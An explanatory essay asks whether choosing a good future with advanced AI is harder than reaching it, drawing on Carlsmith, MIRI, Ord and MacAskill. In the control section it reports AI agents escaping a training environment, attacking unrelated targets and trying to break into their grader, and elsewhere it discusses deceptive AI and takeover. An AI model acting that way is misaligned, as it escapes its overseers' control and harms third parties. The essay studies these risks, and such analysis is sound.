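# Whether reaching a good outcome with advanced AI is harder than specifying that outcome

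## What the question asks

People who think about advanced AI face two problems. One is to say which long-run condition of the world, or *end state*, would be good to aim for. The other is to get there from today, through a period in which AI overtakes human ability while companies and countries compete to build it and nobody can be sure of controlling it. Philosophers, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies disagree about which problem is harder, and some doubt that the two are separate.

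Two people can agree on what a good future with advanced AI looks like and find that this doesn't help them decide how to get there. Suppose both share the hopes that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI cures most major diseases within five to ten years, brings abundance, and helps democracy and freedom to revive. In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calculated that one form of abundance, raising everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States, would increase world output from $76 trillion a year to about $750 trillion. The two people may still disagree about what the leading AI company should do next month. One wants it to continue because a less careful rival will take its place if it stops, while the other wants it to stop because its engineers cannot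 yet tell what their next model will do.

Amodei treats the outcome and the path to it in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the civilisation he hopes for, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about the "rite of passage" that comes before it.

The example may also involve less agreement than it seems to. People who would hate to live in each other's ideal societies can all endorse "freedom". If asked whether parents may redesign their children's genes, or whether AI systems should have a vote, they may find that they never agreed on an end state.

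### Four tasks

The two problems contain four tasks, and writers often run them together.

*Choosing an end state* is a matter of ethics and politics. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Vincent Müller reserves the word "ethics" for cases in which people do not readily know what is right. By this definition, killing with AI is not itself an ethical problem, but the question of whether it is ever permissible is one. He complained that the press tends to write as though everyone already knew what would be most ethical, which reduces the discussion to technical questions about how to achieve a desired outcome.

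*Writing down values for an AI system* is narrower than choosing an end state, because the values describe only how one agent should behave. A company can tell its model to be honest and to refuse requests for weapons without having a view on what the world should be like in 2200. The task is still hard. Russell thinks people are very unlikely to state their objectives completely and correctly enough to ensure that a highly capable machine pursuing them would do good. He compares this to the story of the genie, in which the third wish is always to undo the first two. Choosing an end state and writing down values together make up the *specification problem*.

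*Instilling values* means getting the system to act on the values chosen for it. Knowing them is not enough, since a model can describe honesty accurately and still deceive its user. This task is closest to what most researchers call *alignment*, a word with at least two senses. An aligned system may be one that pursues what its developers or users intend, or one that pursues what is good for people. The two senses conflict when the developers or users intend something bad.

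*Managing the transition* covers everything else that has to go right between today's AI and a settled world that contains AI far more capable than people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, shows why solving alignment isn't enough. He counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on their main abilities, and have not lost control of them. A developer could achieve all that after somebody else's uncontrolled AI was already loose, or could have too little power to restrain less careful rivals. Solving alignment also doesn't determine the end state. Carlsmith requires only that some humans be able to obtain the benefits of superintelligence, so a totalitarian regime that used an obedient system for its own purposes would have solved the problem too.

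Writers disagree about whether instilling values in a machine is part of specifying a good outcome or part of reaching it. If a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop, its designers may have written the wrong instruction, or they may have failed to make the machine care about what they meant. Russell's account favours the first diagnosis. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people fix an objective and the machine optimises it, so instilling takes no separate effort and disaster follows from humans' "imperfect ability to specify human preferences completely and correctly". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment research, started from the second. Its 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, concerns aligning AI with its "operators' goals". The operators already have these goals, and getting a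 machine to adopt them is part of reaching the outcome. Carlsmith goes further in that direction. His definition of solving the alignment problem depends on whether a system goes rogue, and in earlier notes, also titled *what is it to solve the alignment problem*, he granted that the definition was "somewhat deviant".

Today's language models fit the standard model loosely. Developers train them on examples and feedback, and the resulting behaviour can differ from the values the developers wrote down. That is a reason to treat instilling values as a separate task. The classification also affects which problem seems harder. If a company writes an excellent list of values and its model cheats anyway, people who count instilling values as part of specification will see the failure as evidence that specification is harder, while people who count it as part of reaching the outcome will conclude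 the opposite.

### Speed, coordination and control

The *transition problem* is how to get through the transition to advanced AI without catastrophe or a permanent loss of good options. The endpoint is usually *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. Carlsmith compares it with individual experts, whereas *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares it with large organisations of people. The transition problem has three parts.

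*Speed* is a problem because AI can change faster than the institutions that have to respond to it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the example of AI models going from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies within four years. That is the length of one US presidential term, so by the end of its term a government can face a different kind of AI from the one it was elected to deal with.

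Speed also affects how much the other tasks matter. One participant in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a discussion of essays by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, said that changing the first very capable AI's goals would have enormous influence if that AI quickly became the single dominant power. If many generations of AI instead slowly came to make up most of the economy, the participant thought it looked much harder to predictably steer the result through the first systems' goals.

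*Coordination* is a problem because a developer who slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a common pace.

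*Control* is a problem because AI systems may act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked to, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could do catastrophic harm.

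The far end of this scale is what Carlsmith calls loss of control, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. His definition excludes cases in which people give power away voluntarily, such as a *handover*, in which humanity grants AI systems lasting authority over its major decisions. However, a handover would make any later rogue behaviour far more effective.

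Some writers think that attention to rogue AI misses the larger danger. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that this danger comes from the raw power superintelligence would confer and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. On that view, people could instil values in AI perfectly and still have most of the transition problem left to solve.

### How the question developed

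People treated the goal as settled long before computers existed. Russell quotes Aristotle, "We deliberate not about ends, but about means", and traces a line from this to the standard model, in which the researcher supplies the end and the machine looks for the means. The worry about control is nearly as old as the field of AI. In 1951, Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Russell believes Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives that people had given them and that turned out to conflict with human benefit, which would make this early warning about control a warning about specification too.

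Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, separated the problem of reaching a good outcome from the problem of specifying it in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. He distinguished technical failure, in which an AI does not work as its builders expected, from philosophical failure, in which they succeed in building the wrong thing. He regarded both as open dangers. For the choice of values, he proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both problems to a wide readership. Bostrom gave separate chapters to keeping control of a superintelligent system, loading values into it and deciding which values to load, and he presented none of these problems as solved.

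Later writers asked whether the choice of values has to come first. One proposal is a *long reflection*, a safe and stable period in which humanity works out what to aim at before committing to it. William MacAskill's related idea of *viatopia* is an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Russell suggested a comparable approach for machines, in which an AI that remains uncertain about the true objective has a reason to defer to people and accept correction. Carlsmith expects AI itself to help, and he lists advice on difficult ethical and philosophical questions among the things safe superintelligence could contribute to the transition.

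Postponement makes the specification problem less urgent but the transition more demanding. Humanity has to reach the period of reflection with its options still open, which means avoiding *lock-in*, a state of affairs that becomes nearly impossible to reverse. Someone still has to decide which options are worth preserving.

### The question in late 2026

The question has become pressing because AI now does a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which the company had not yet achieved. Partial forms are already in use. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, and AI took part in more than 90% of the research, as Dunya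 News reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The evaluation group METR studied the effect from inside the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. The heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development in September, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published further proposals on 30 November, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote OpenAI's warning that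 even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control".

There are four main positions on which problem is harder. Those who think the transition is harder argue that people could accept many different good futures, or postpone choosing among them, but that nobody has shown how to get through rapid change and rivalry with those futures still available. Those who think choosing the outcome is harder reply that after a safe transition humanity would still face a decision it does not know how to make, and that a confident mistake could last indefinitely. A third group argues that the problems can't be separated, because the transition determines who gets to choose and which options remain, and the values people build into early systems affect how the transition goes. A fourth group rejects the framing because it doesn't see the transition as a special problem. It expects AI to resemble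 what Genewein and colleagues, describing this possibility, call a "normal technology", with effects no larger than the internet's and slow enough for societies to adapt.

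## The case that the transition is the harder problem

People who think the transition is harder can agree that ethics is difficult and still argue that humanity has more time to work on it, because the choice of an end state can wait. They also argue that developers cannot yet meet even a very modest goal, and that some mistakes during the transition would leave nobody able to correct them.

### Postponing the choice

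In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a three-phase plan for humanity, which the commentary *What is existential security?* quotes at length. People would first reach *existential security*, in which the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential is low and stays low. They would then undertake the long reflection, and act on its conclusions only afterward. In a passage that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, Ord writes that a secure humanity would "have room to breathe".

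MacAskill, who promoted the idea alongside Ord, wants the delay because thoughtful people have been confidently wrong about morality. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. In 2018 MacAskill suggested that AI systems could supply arguments during the reflection while people kept the judgement about right and wrong. He thought it reckless to simply tell an AI to work out what is right and do it. Barnett, in *peterbarnett's Shortform*, quotes a later passage in which MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia and compares humanity to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will keep options open.

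The argument that the transition is harder takes two premises from this plan. The first is that humanity loses little by leaving its end state undecided for a long time. MacAskill estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for half a billion years or more, so a million years of reflection would use at most 0.2% of that time. The second is that nobody can postpone the transition, because AI development is already under way and continues whether or not anyone has a plan for it. If both are true, people can know that the next step is to reach safety without knowing what the best future looks like, and if they fail to reach safety they will lose that future even if they know exactly what they want.

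### A low bar

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) asked for much less than a good future. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one "pivotal" task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He wasn't asking for proof of safety, an exact match with human values, or a machine that could settle moral dilemmas.

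A pivotal task, in his sense, is one that stops everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to indicate how powerful the system would have to be. He thinks the world needs such a task because, two years after the leading developer becomes able to build a world-destroying AI, five others will be able to build one too. He believes that no task is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop them.

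The argument is that, with present techniques, developers cannot get a powerful AI to respect even a goal as easy to state as leaving some people alive. If so, the difficulty doesn't come from the subtlety of human values, and a better theory of the good would not remove it.

*The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to its views, which was also posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2025, supports the claim about present techniques. It distinguishes *outer alignment*, picking the right goal for an AI, from *inner alignment*, getting any particular goal into the AI. MIRI considers both unsolved and inner alignment more fundamental. In its view, developers are nowhere near being able to give an AI a goal they have chosen. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection optimized for one simple target, the spread of an organism's genes, but produced people who pursue sweet and fatty food even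 when it harms them. The target was already exact, so stating it more precisely would not have prevented this.

This is a strong argument against the view that a well-written list of values would make superintelligence safe, but it is weaker as a comparison between the two problems. Yudkowsky's standard is survival, and a good outcome requires more than that. He claims that practically all the difficulty lies in getting the risk of extinction below near-certainty, and that reducing it to 5% would then take only slightly more effort. But this leaves open how good the survivors' world would be.

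The argument also depends on his pessimism. Carlsmith complains that people discussing pivotal acts often assume doom is the default, which he does not take for granted. Someone who expects developers to build systems that leave everyone alive will think the low bar is within reach and worry more about what comes after it.

### Failures that allow no second try

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. MIRI describes modern AI development as trying many approaches, learning from mistakes and eventually getting a system working. The third argument is that this method fails for the first AI able to overpower humanity, because if that system has the wrong goals, its makers will not be alive to fix them.

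Weaker systems could in principle provide the missing lessons. MIRI doubts that they will, because a system with no real chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that does have a chance. It compares learning from weaker systems to vetting a candidate for great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Yudkowsky adds that some problems, such as an AI behaving well in order to deceive its programmers, will appear only in more capable systems. If such deception appears about as early as the average problem, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it.

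Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't think the solutions have to be complicated. He suggests that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thinks the problem is lethal because people have to find the solutions under a time limit and without retries. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene soon.

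The weak point is the claim that people will learn too little from earlier failures. In September 2026, an agent's escape led OpenAI to halt its most capable training. This was a serious failure of control, and the company was still able to respond. MIRI could answer that the agent had no prospect of overpowering anyone. How much people learn also depends on how long they work with systems of roughly human ability. In the LessWrong discussion of *The problem*, one critic judged a takeover about three times less likely if developers have such systems for three years before anything obviously superintelligent exists. This is one person's estimate, but a threefold cut would bring even MIRI's 90% down to 30%, which might call for a different policy.

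### Carlsmith's model of a safe route

The three arguments give reasons why the transition is hard, but not ways to make it easier. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) tries to find such ways for one part of the transition, the risk of losing control.

He starts by separating what people can change from what they can't. The *problem profile* is the set of technical facts that determine how hard alignment is, such as which kinds of training lead AI systems to scheme against their developers, or how much competitiveness a developer gives up by keeping an AI's reasoning readable. Nature sets these facts, and nobody yet knows most of them. The *competence profile* is the range of problem profiles on which a civilisation would avoid losing control. Putting the two together gives the overall chance of avoiding failure:

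P(no failure) = sum over all profiles of P(profile) × P(no failure, given that profile)

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance the problem is easy, a 30% chance it is moderate and a 20% chance it is hard, and that humanity's chances of avoiding failure in these cases are 95%, 60% and 10%. The overall chance is then 67.5%. Raising humanity's chances in the moderate case from 60% to 80% adds six percentage points, while raising them in the hard case from 10% to 20% adds only two.

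Carlsmith therefore wants people to improve competence where doing so helps most, which may not be in the worst case. Someone who prepares mainly for a world where anyone can turn an old iPhone into a hostile superintelligence may end up supporting a highly coercive world government. He still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to strategies that amount to dying if it is.

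The next step is to ask what competence consists of. Carlsmith gives each developer a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a *safety range*, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its safety range. Three *security factors* help it to do so:

- *Safety progress* extends the safety range, for example through better control of an AI's motives or tighter limits on what it can do.
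- *Risk evaluation* tracks where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and forecasts where the next system will fall.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to slow, stop or redirect development before the frontier leaves the range.

He compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

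An invented example shows how the factors depend on one another. AI capability runs along a single scale, with superintelligence at level 40. A developer's frontier starts at level 10 and rises by 4 levels a year. Its safety range starts at level 16 and rises by 2 levels a year. The margin of 6 levels therefore shrinks by 2 a year, and after three years both are at level 22. After that, the developer can't build new frontier systems safely. It reaches superintelligence seven and a half years from the start, when its safety range extends only to level 31.

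| Case | Frontier leaves the safety range | Frontier reaches level 40 | Safety range reaches level 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Year 3 | Year 7.5 | Year 12 |
| Safety progress doubles | Never | Year 7.5 | Year 6 |
| The developer slows down at the edge of its range | Never | Year 12 | Year 12 |
| It slows down, but overestimates its range by 4 levels | Year 3 | Year 10 | Year 12 |
| It slows down, but a rival two years behind does not | Year 7 (rival) | Year 9.5 (rival) | Year 12 |

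Doubling the rate of safety progress solves the developer's problem without delaying superintelligence. Restraint alone also solves it, but delays superintelligence by four and a half years. Combined with restraint, raising the rate of safety progress by only half, to 3 levels a year, cuts that delay to six months.

Restraint is of little use without risk evaluation, even though risk evaluation changes neither the frontier nor the range. The developer that overestimates its range intends to be careful, but it slows down in year 5 instead of year 3 and builds superintelligence two years before it can do so safely.

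The last row adds a rival that uses the same safety research and never slows down. The careful developer's restraint now delays superintelligence by only two years, the length of its lead, and somebody still builds it unsafely. For this reason, Carlsmith also counts restraint across a whole civilisation, including agreements and regulation.

The real rates are unknown, and Carlsmith makes no claim about them. He notes that someone who thinks AI is safe by default might set no limit on the safety range. But none of the example's figures depends on the end state the developer prefers, which supports the view that people can work on the transition without first agreeing on an end state.

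### Waystations, and the option of staying away

Carlsmith suggests aiming for *waystations*, intermediate goals that would make the rest of the route to a good future easier, instead of planning the whole route. One is a global pause in frontier AI development. Another is a set of AI systems, short of superintelligence, that can safely do alignment research. A third is enhanced human thinking, for instance through whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain that keeps the person's abilities and motives. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leaders favour a pause first, then enhanced humans who would work out alignment. Each waystation still needs a plan for what comes next; a pause with no plan for ending it, for example, only keeps frontier AI where it is.

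People could also choose not to build superintelligent agents, which Carlsmith calls *avoiding* the alignment problem. They *handle* the problem if they build such agents and keep control but cannot safely use the agents' main abilities, and they *solve* it only if they can also use those abilities safely. Any of these can count as "victory" if people also get the main benefits of superintelligence. People who avoid the problem might get those benefits from narrower AI systems or brain emulations. Keeping control while giving up some of the main benefits is a "costly non-failure", which Carlsmith would accept if necessary.

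Avoiding superintelligence matters to the comparison because it requires great restraint but no theory of what values to give a machine. It may also make the transition less safe, because people might lose the help that Carlsmith hopes to get from safe superintelligence.

### What an aligned superintelligence could not do later

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue against solving alignment first and relying on safe superintelligence to handle every other problem. They expect AI to compress many decades of technological progress into a few years and to raise a series of "grand challenges", many of which are not about alignment. They see limited value in preparing now for some of these, such as advanced nanotechnology and technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late.

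Other challenges will arrive before there is a superintelligence to help. These include AI takeover, new weapons, damage to society's ability to reason, and seizures of power by people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a human takeover could come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI would be assisting willing people who already had some power. Those people would then control the later, more capable systems, so nobody else could ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power.

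Some problems that arise late also have early deadlines. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the last major treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly sixty years. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and a clever adviser may not be able to shorten that by much. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because the winner would no longer have a reason to share. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources in a world with superintelligence to a 20% chance of having all of them.

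Getting help from AI also takes preparation, because officials may lack access to the best systems, distrust them, or follow only the advice they already like.

All this makes the transition problem larger than alignment, which strengthens the case that it is harder. It also limits how much people can postpone, because some early decisions concern values. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if a president orders something that may conflict with the constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses. They accept that these questions are secondary to whether anyone can align superhuman AI at all, but they still want people to answer them in advance, because the standards developers write for today's systems could carry over to superintelligent advisers.

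### Whether a safe holding period would last

The postponement argument assumes that humanity can reach a safe condition and stay in it. The longer people intend to stay, the safer that condition must be. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals for a reflection lasting anywhere from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's million years. If the risk of permanent catastrophe were 1% per century, humanity would have a 95% chance of avoiding one for five centuries, a 37% chance for ten thousand years, and practically no chance for a million. Ord's answer is that the risk must keep falling. If it starts at 1% and drops by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is slightly above 90%, however many centuries pass. So a long reflection requires institutions that keep getting better at preventing disasters for as long as it lasts.

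A long reflection also requires that nobody settles the question in the meantime, even by accident. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reproduces an excerpt in which Hanson, an economist, observes that many small local choices tend to move together, and that within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He thinks preventing such drift for centuries would be far harder than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, because it would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination. Supporters could reply that a reflection only has to stop the few changes that would close off large parts of the future, but they would then have to say which changes those are.

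*Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, reports the related criticism that people could hardly eliminate existential risk without making large and irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. The long reflection was supposed to come before those decisions. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), identifies one way they could come first. He supports building the capacity to restrain AI, but his main worry about international restraint is that many versions of it would concentrate power. A body that could restrain every developer might also be able to decide what humanity does next.

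AI could then make such a decision last. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep restoring its workforce from that copy. People who care most about preventing suffering have another reason for caution, because careful and modest thinkers who control the future would probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. The danger lies in futures that such people don't control, where a plan for reflection offers no protection.

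The premise that nobody can postpone the transition is also doubtful. A worldwide halt to AI development would postpone it, and MIRI calls for one, enforced through tight control of the hardware. MIRI thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. Governments may not have this option for long. *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper, examines developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to.

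Delaying advanced AI and delaying the choice of an end state therefore both depend on worldwide cooperation, and the long reflection would need it for much longer. The remaining asymmetry is in timing. Rival governments and companies would have to arrange a halt soon, with the tools they have now, whereas they could arrange the reflection after the transition, with far more wealth and perhaps superintelligent help.

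They could also begin with something smaller than a general freeze. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without widespread approval, at least for a time. This would keep one very large decision open while people went on changing nearly everything else.

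## The case that choosing the outcome is the harder problem

Keeping a decision open helps only if people later make it well. Those who think choosing the outcome is the harder problem accept that humanity might survive the transition with enormous wealth and its options intact. They think humanity would probably still miss most of the value it could have achieved, because only a small share of possible futures are very good and nobody knows which ones they are.

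*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, compares reaching a near-best future, or *eutopia*, to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to succeed if the island is large and close. It can also succeed if the navigators know where to steer, or if the crew can send out scouting boats and not everyone has to land. The essay is about the size of the island. A sequel covers navigation, which stands for moral agreement, and the boats, which stand for bargains between groups that disagree.

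### What counts as missing the target

MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to define what it means for one future to be "half as good" as another. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between a best feasible future and near-term extinction. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 a "eutopia". The scale doesn't cover moral views under which some pairs of prospects can't be ranked.

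MacAskill and Moorhouse then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Anyone who values this society below 0.5 must prefer a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction to it. They admit that this is not intuitive, but conclude that the society could easily fall below 0.5.

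Choosing an outcome is hard partly because the people living in it might be making a grave moral mistake without noticing, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery. According to many moral views, people are making such mistakes today. Every year, tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery, and people who think abortion is killing count more than 70 million deaths from it.

A rich future would raise new questions that people could answer wrongly. If people own digital minds the way they own software, they may leave vast numbers of beings far worse off than necessary. If they give those minds the vote, a fast-growing digital population could soon outnumber human voters, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. Hedonists, who think only experience matters to wellbeing, might fill a galaxy with blissful minds that know nothing and love nobody. People who value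 knowledge and friendship would see that as an almost total waste. Leaving most stars untouched would also be risky, because on views that favour creating more happy lives, it would lose nearly all the possible value.

### One bad score among many good ones

A single mistake can do this much damage if the value of the future is a product of several factors. As an invented example, suppose there are five factors: the treatment of digital minds, population size, individual wellbeing, diversity and freedom. A civilisation that scores 0.1 on its treatment of digital minds and 0.9 on the other four has an average score of 0.74, but the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.07. Even scoring 0.9 on all five gives only 0.59. To reach 0.5 with equal scores, a civilisation needs about 0.87 on each of five factors, or about 0.93 on each of ten.

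In Forethought's toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future has a value of 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48, while one better than 75% has a value of only 0.034. If 0.48 is the best people could hope for, only about 1.5% of futures achieve even half of that.

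Much of this pessimism comes from treating the factors as independent. A civilisation wise enough to settle one of these questions might well settle the others. If the five scores always moved together, about 13% of futures would achieve at least half the value of the best one in a thousand, more than eight times the share when the scores are independent. Whether to multiply the scores at all is also a moral question. Someone who averaged them instead would give the civilisation in the example 0.74 and consider it mostly great.

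### Fussy and easygoing moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse also approach the question through moral theory. They call a moral view *fussy* if, on that view, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one, and *easygoing* if a wide range does.

Some views set no upper limit on value. The most plausible of these, they think, are roughly linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. The best way of turning resources into value is probably far better than nearly all the others, so filling every reachable galaxy with merely pleasant societies would also fall far short.

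An easygoing view has to put an upper limit on the value of the difference that humanity makes, so that humanity can get close to the limit with modest means. Limiting the value of the whole universe doesn't have this effect. The universe probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, so humanity can move the total only a tiny distance along the curve towards the limit. Over that distance a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so in practice the view is linear.

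Choosing the outcome also requires deciding how good and bad things combine. Let v(x) = x / (1 + |x|) convert x units of good into value, so that value rises towards 1 as good things accumulate and falls towards −1 as bad things do. A common-sense utopia around one star counts as one unit, so its value is v(1) = 0.5. Now suppose humanity settles all 10²² stars within reach, and one of them is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good.

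- If people value the good and the bad separately and then add the results, they get v(10²² − 1) + v(−1), which is just under 0.5. One resource in 10²² has kept the future from being mostly great.
- If they subtract the bad from the good first, they get v(10²² − 2), which is practically 1.

Subtracting first gives an easygoing view, but it has odd consequences. Suppose millions of happy galaxies exactly offset a million galaxies of misery. The balance is 0, the same as for extinction. Adding one more happy star system raises it to 0.5, as though the misery had never happened.

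MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible views are fussy. A sceptic could reply that if one bad star among ten thousand billion billion can eliminate half of all value, perhaps something is wrong with that way of measuring value. The alternative is also strange, so the verdict depends partly on which strange view a person finds easier to accept.

### Whether people would find the target

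Few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for flight. The sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), asks whether future people would similarly aim for the best future.

People might reach a good outcome if most of those with power came to agree on what is good and wanted to bring it about. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and freedom. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may end once people have plenty of them and turn to what they want for its own sake. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection so far to two people who have each walked ten metres from the same spot. They are bound to be close together, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart.

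Past moral progress offers only limited reassurance. People raised on modern values tend to see history as an improvement because it led to those values. Many advances also happened because the wronged group organised and protested. Chickens, which humans kill at a rate of some 200 million a day, can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy servitude.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad logic, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would lead people to agree. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, they may be so alien that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If no such truths exist, the advisers can only develop each person's starting values, which leave too much undecided. Two people who both became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences, in which kinds of mind, are the best use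 of resources. Many people might not ask for such advice.

They find trade more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share resources. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

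These bargains require someone with the right values to have something to offer, which is less likely if a few people hold all the power. They also work poorly between groups that each want to fill the universe with their own exact ideal. Bargaining also allows extortion. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a person who cares about them hands over resources. If bad things matter more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the future's value.

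In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and Forethought gives his latest figure as 5% to 10%. These figures are judgements, but on his view a civilisation that survives the transition would, on average, lose at least nine-tenths of its potential.

### Specifying a procedure instead of an answer

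Bostrom points out that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Even the right theory would leave questions open. Someone certain that only pleasure matters would still have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy brain contain twice as much pleasure as one. If people can't specify a good outcome directly, Bostrom suggests they describe an abstract standard and let a superintelligence work out what meets it, an approach he calls *indirect normativity*. *Superintelligence 14*, part of a reading guide to his book, summarises the idea as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI.

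The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially hard to implement in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He may be right about ordinary conduct, but a machine could behave decently by today's standards without anyone knowing what a galaxy's resources should be used for.

The best-known procedure is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. CEV extends this to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further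 together. It would act only where the resulting wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky describes three things that should make the AI cautious. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, *muddle* is how far the wish contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. He also proposes that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to impose it. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying cheesecake. Two days after drafting these rules, Yudkowsky decided they might not belong in the first version of the procedure, whose main purpose is to find out what humanity would want to replace it with.

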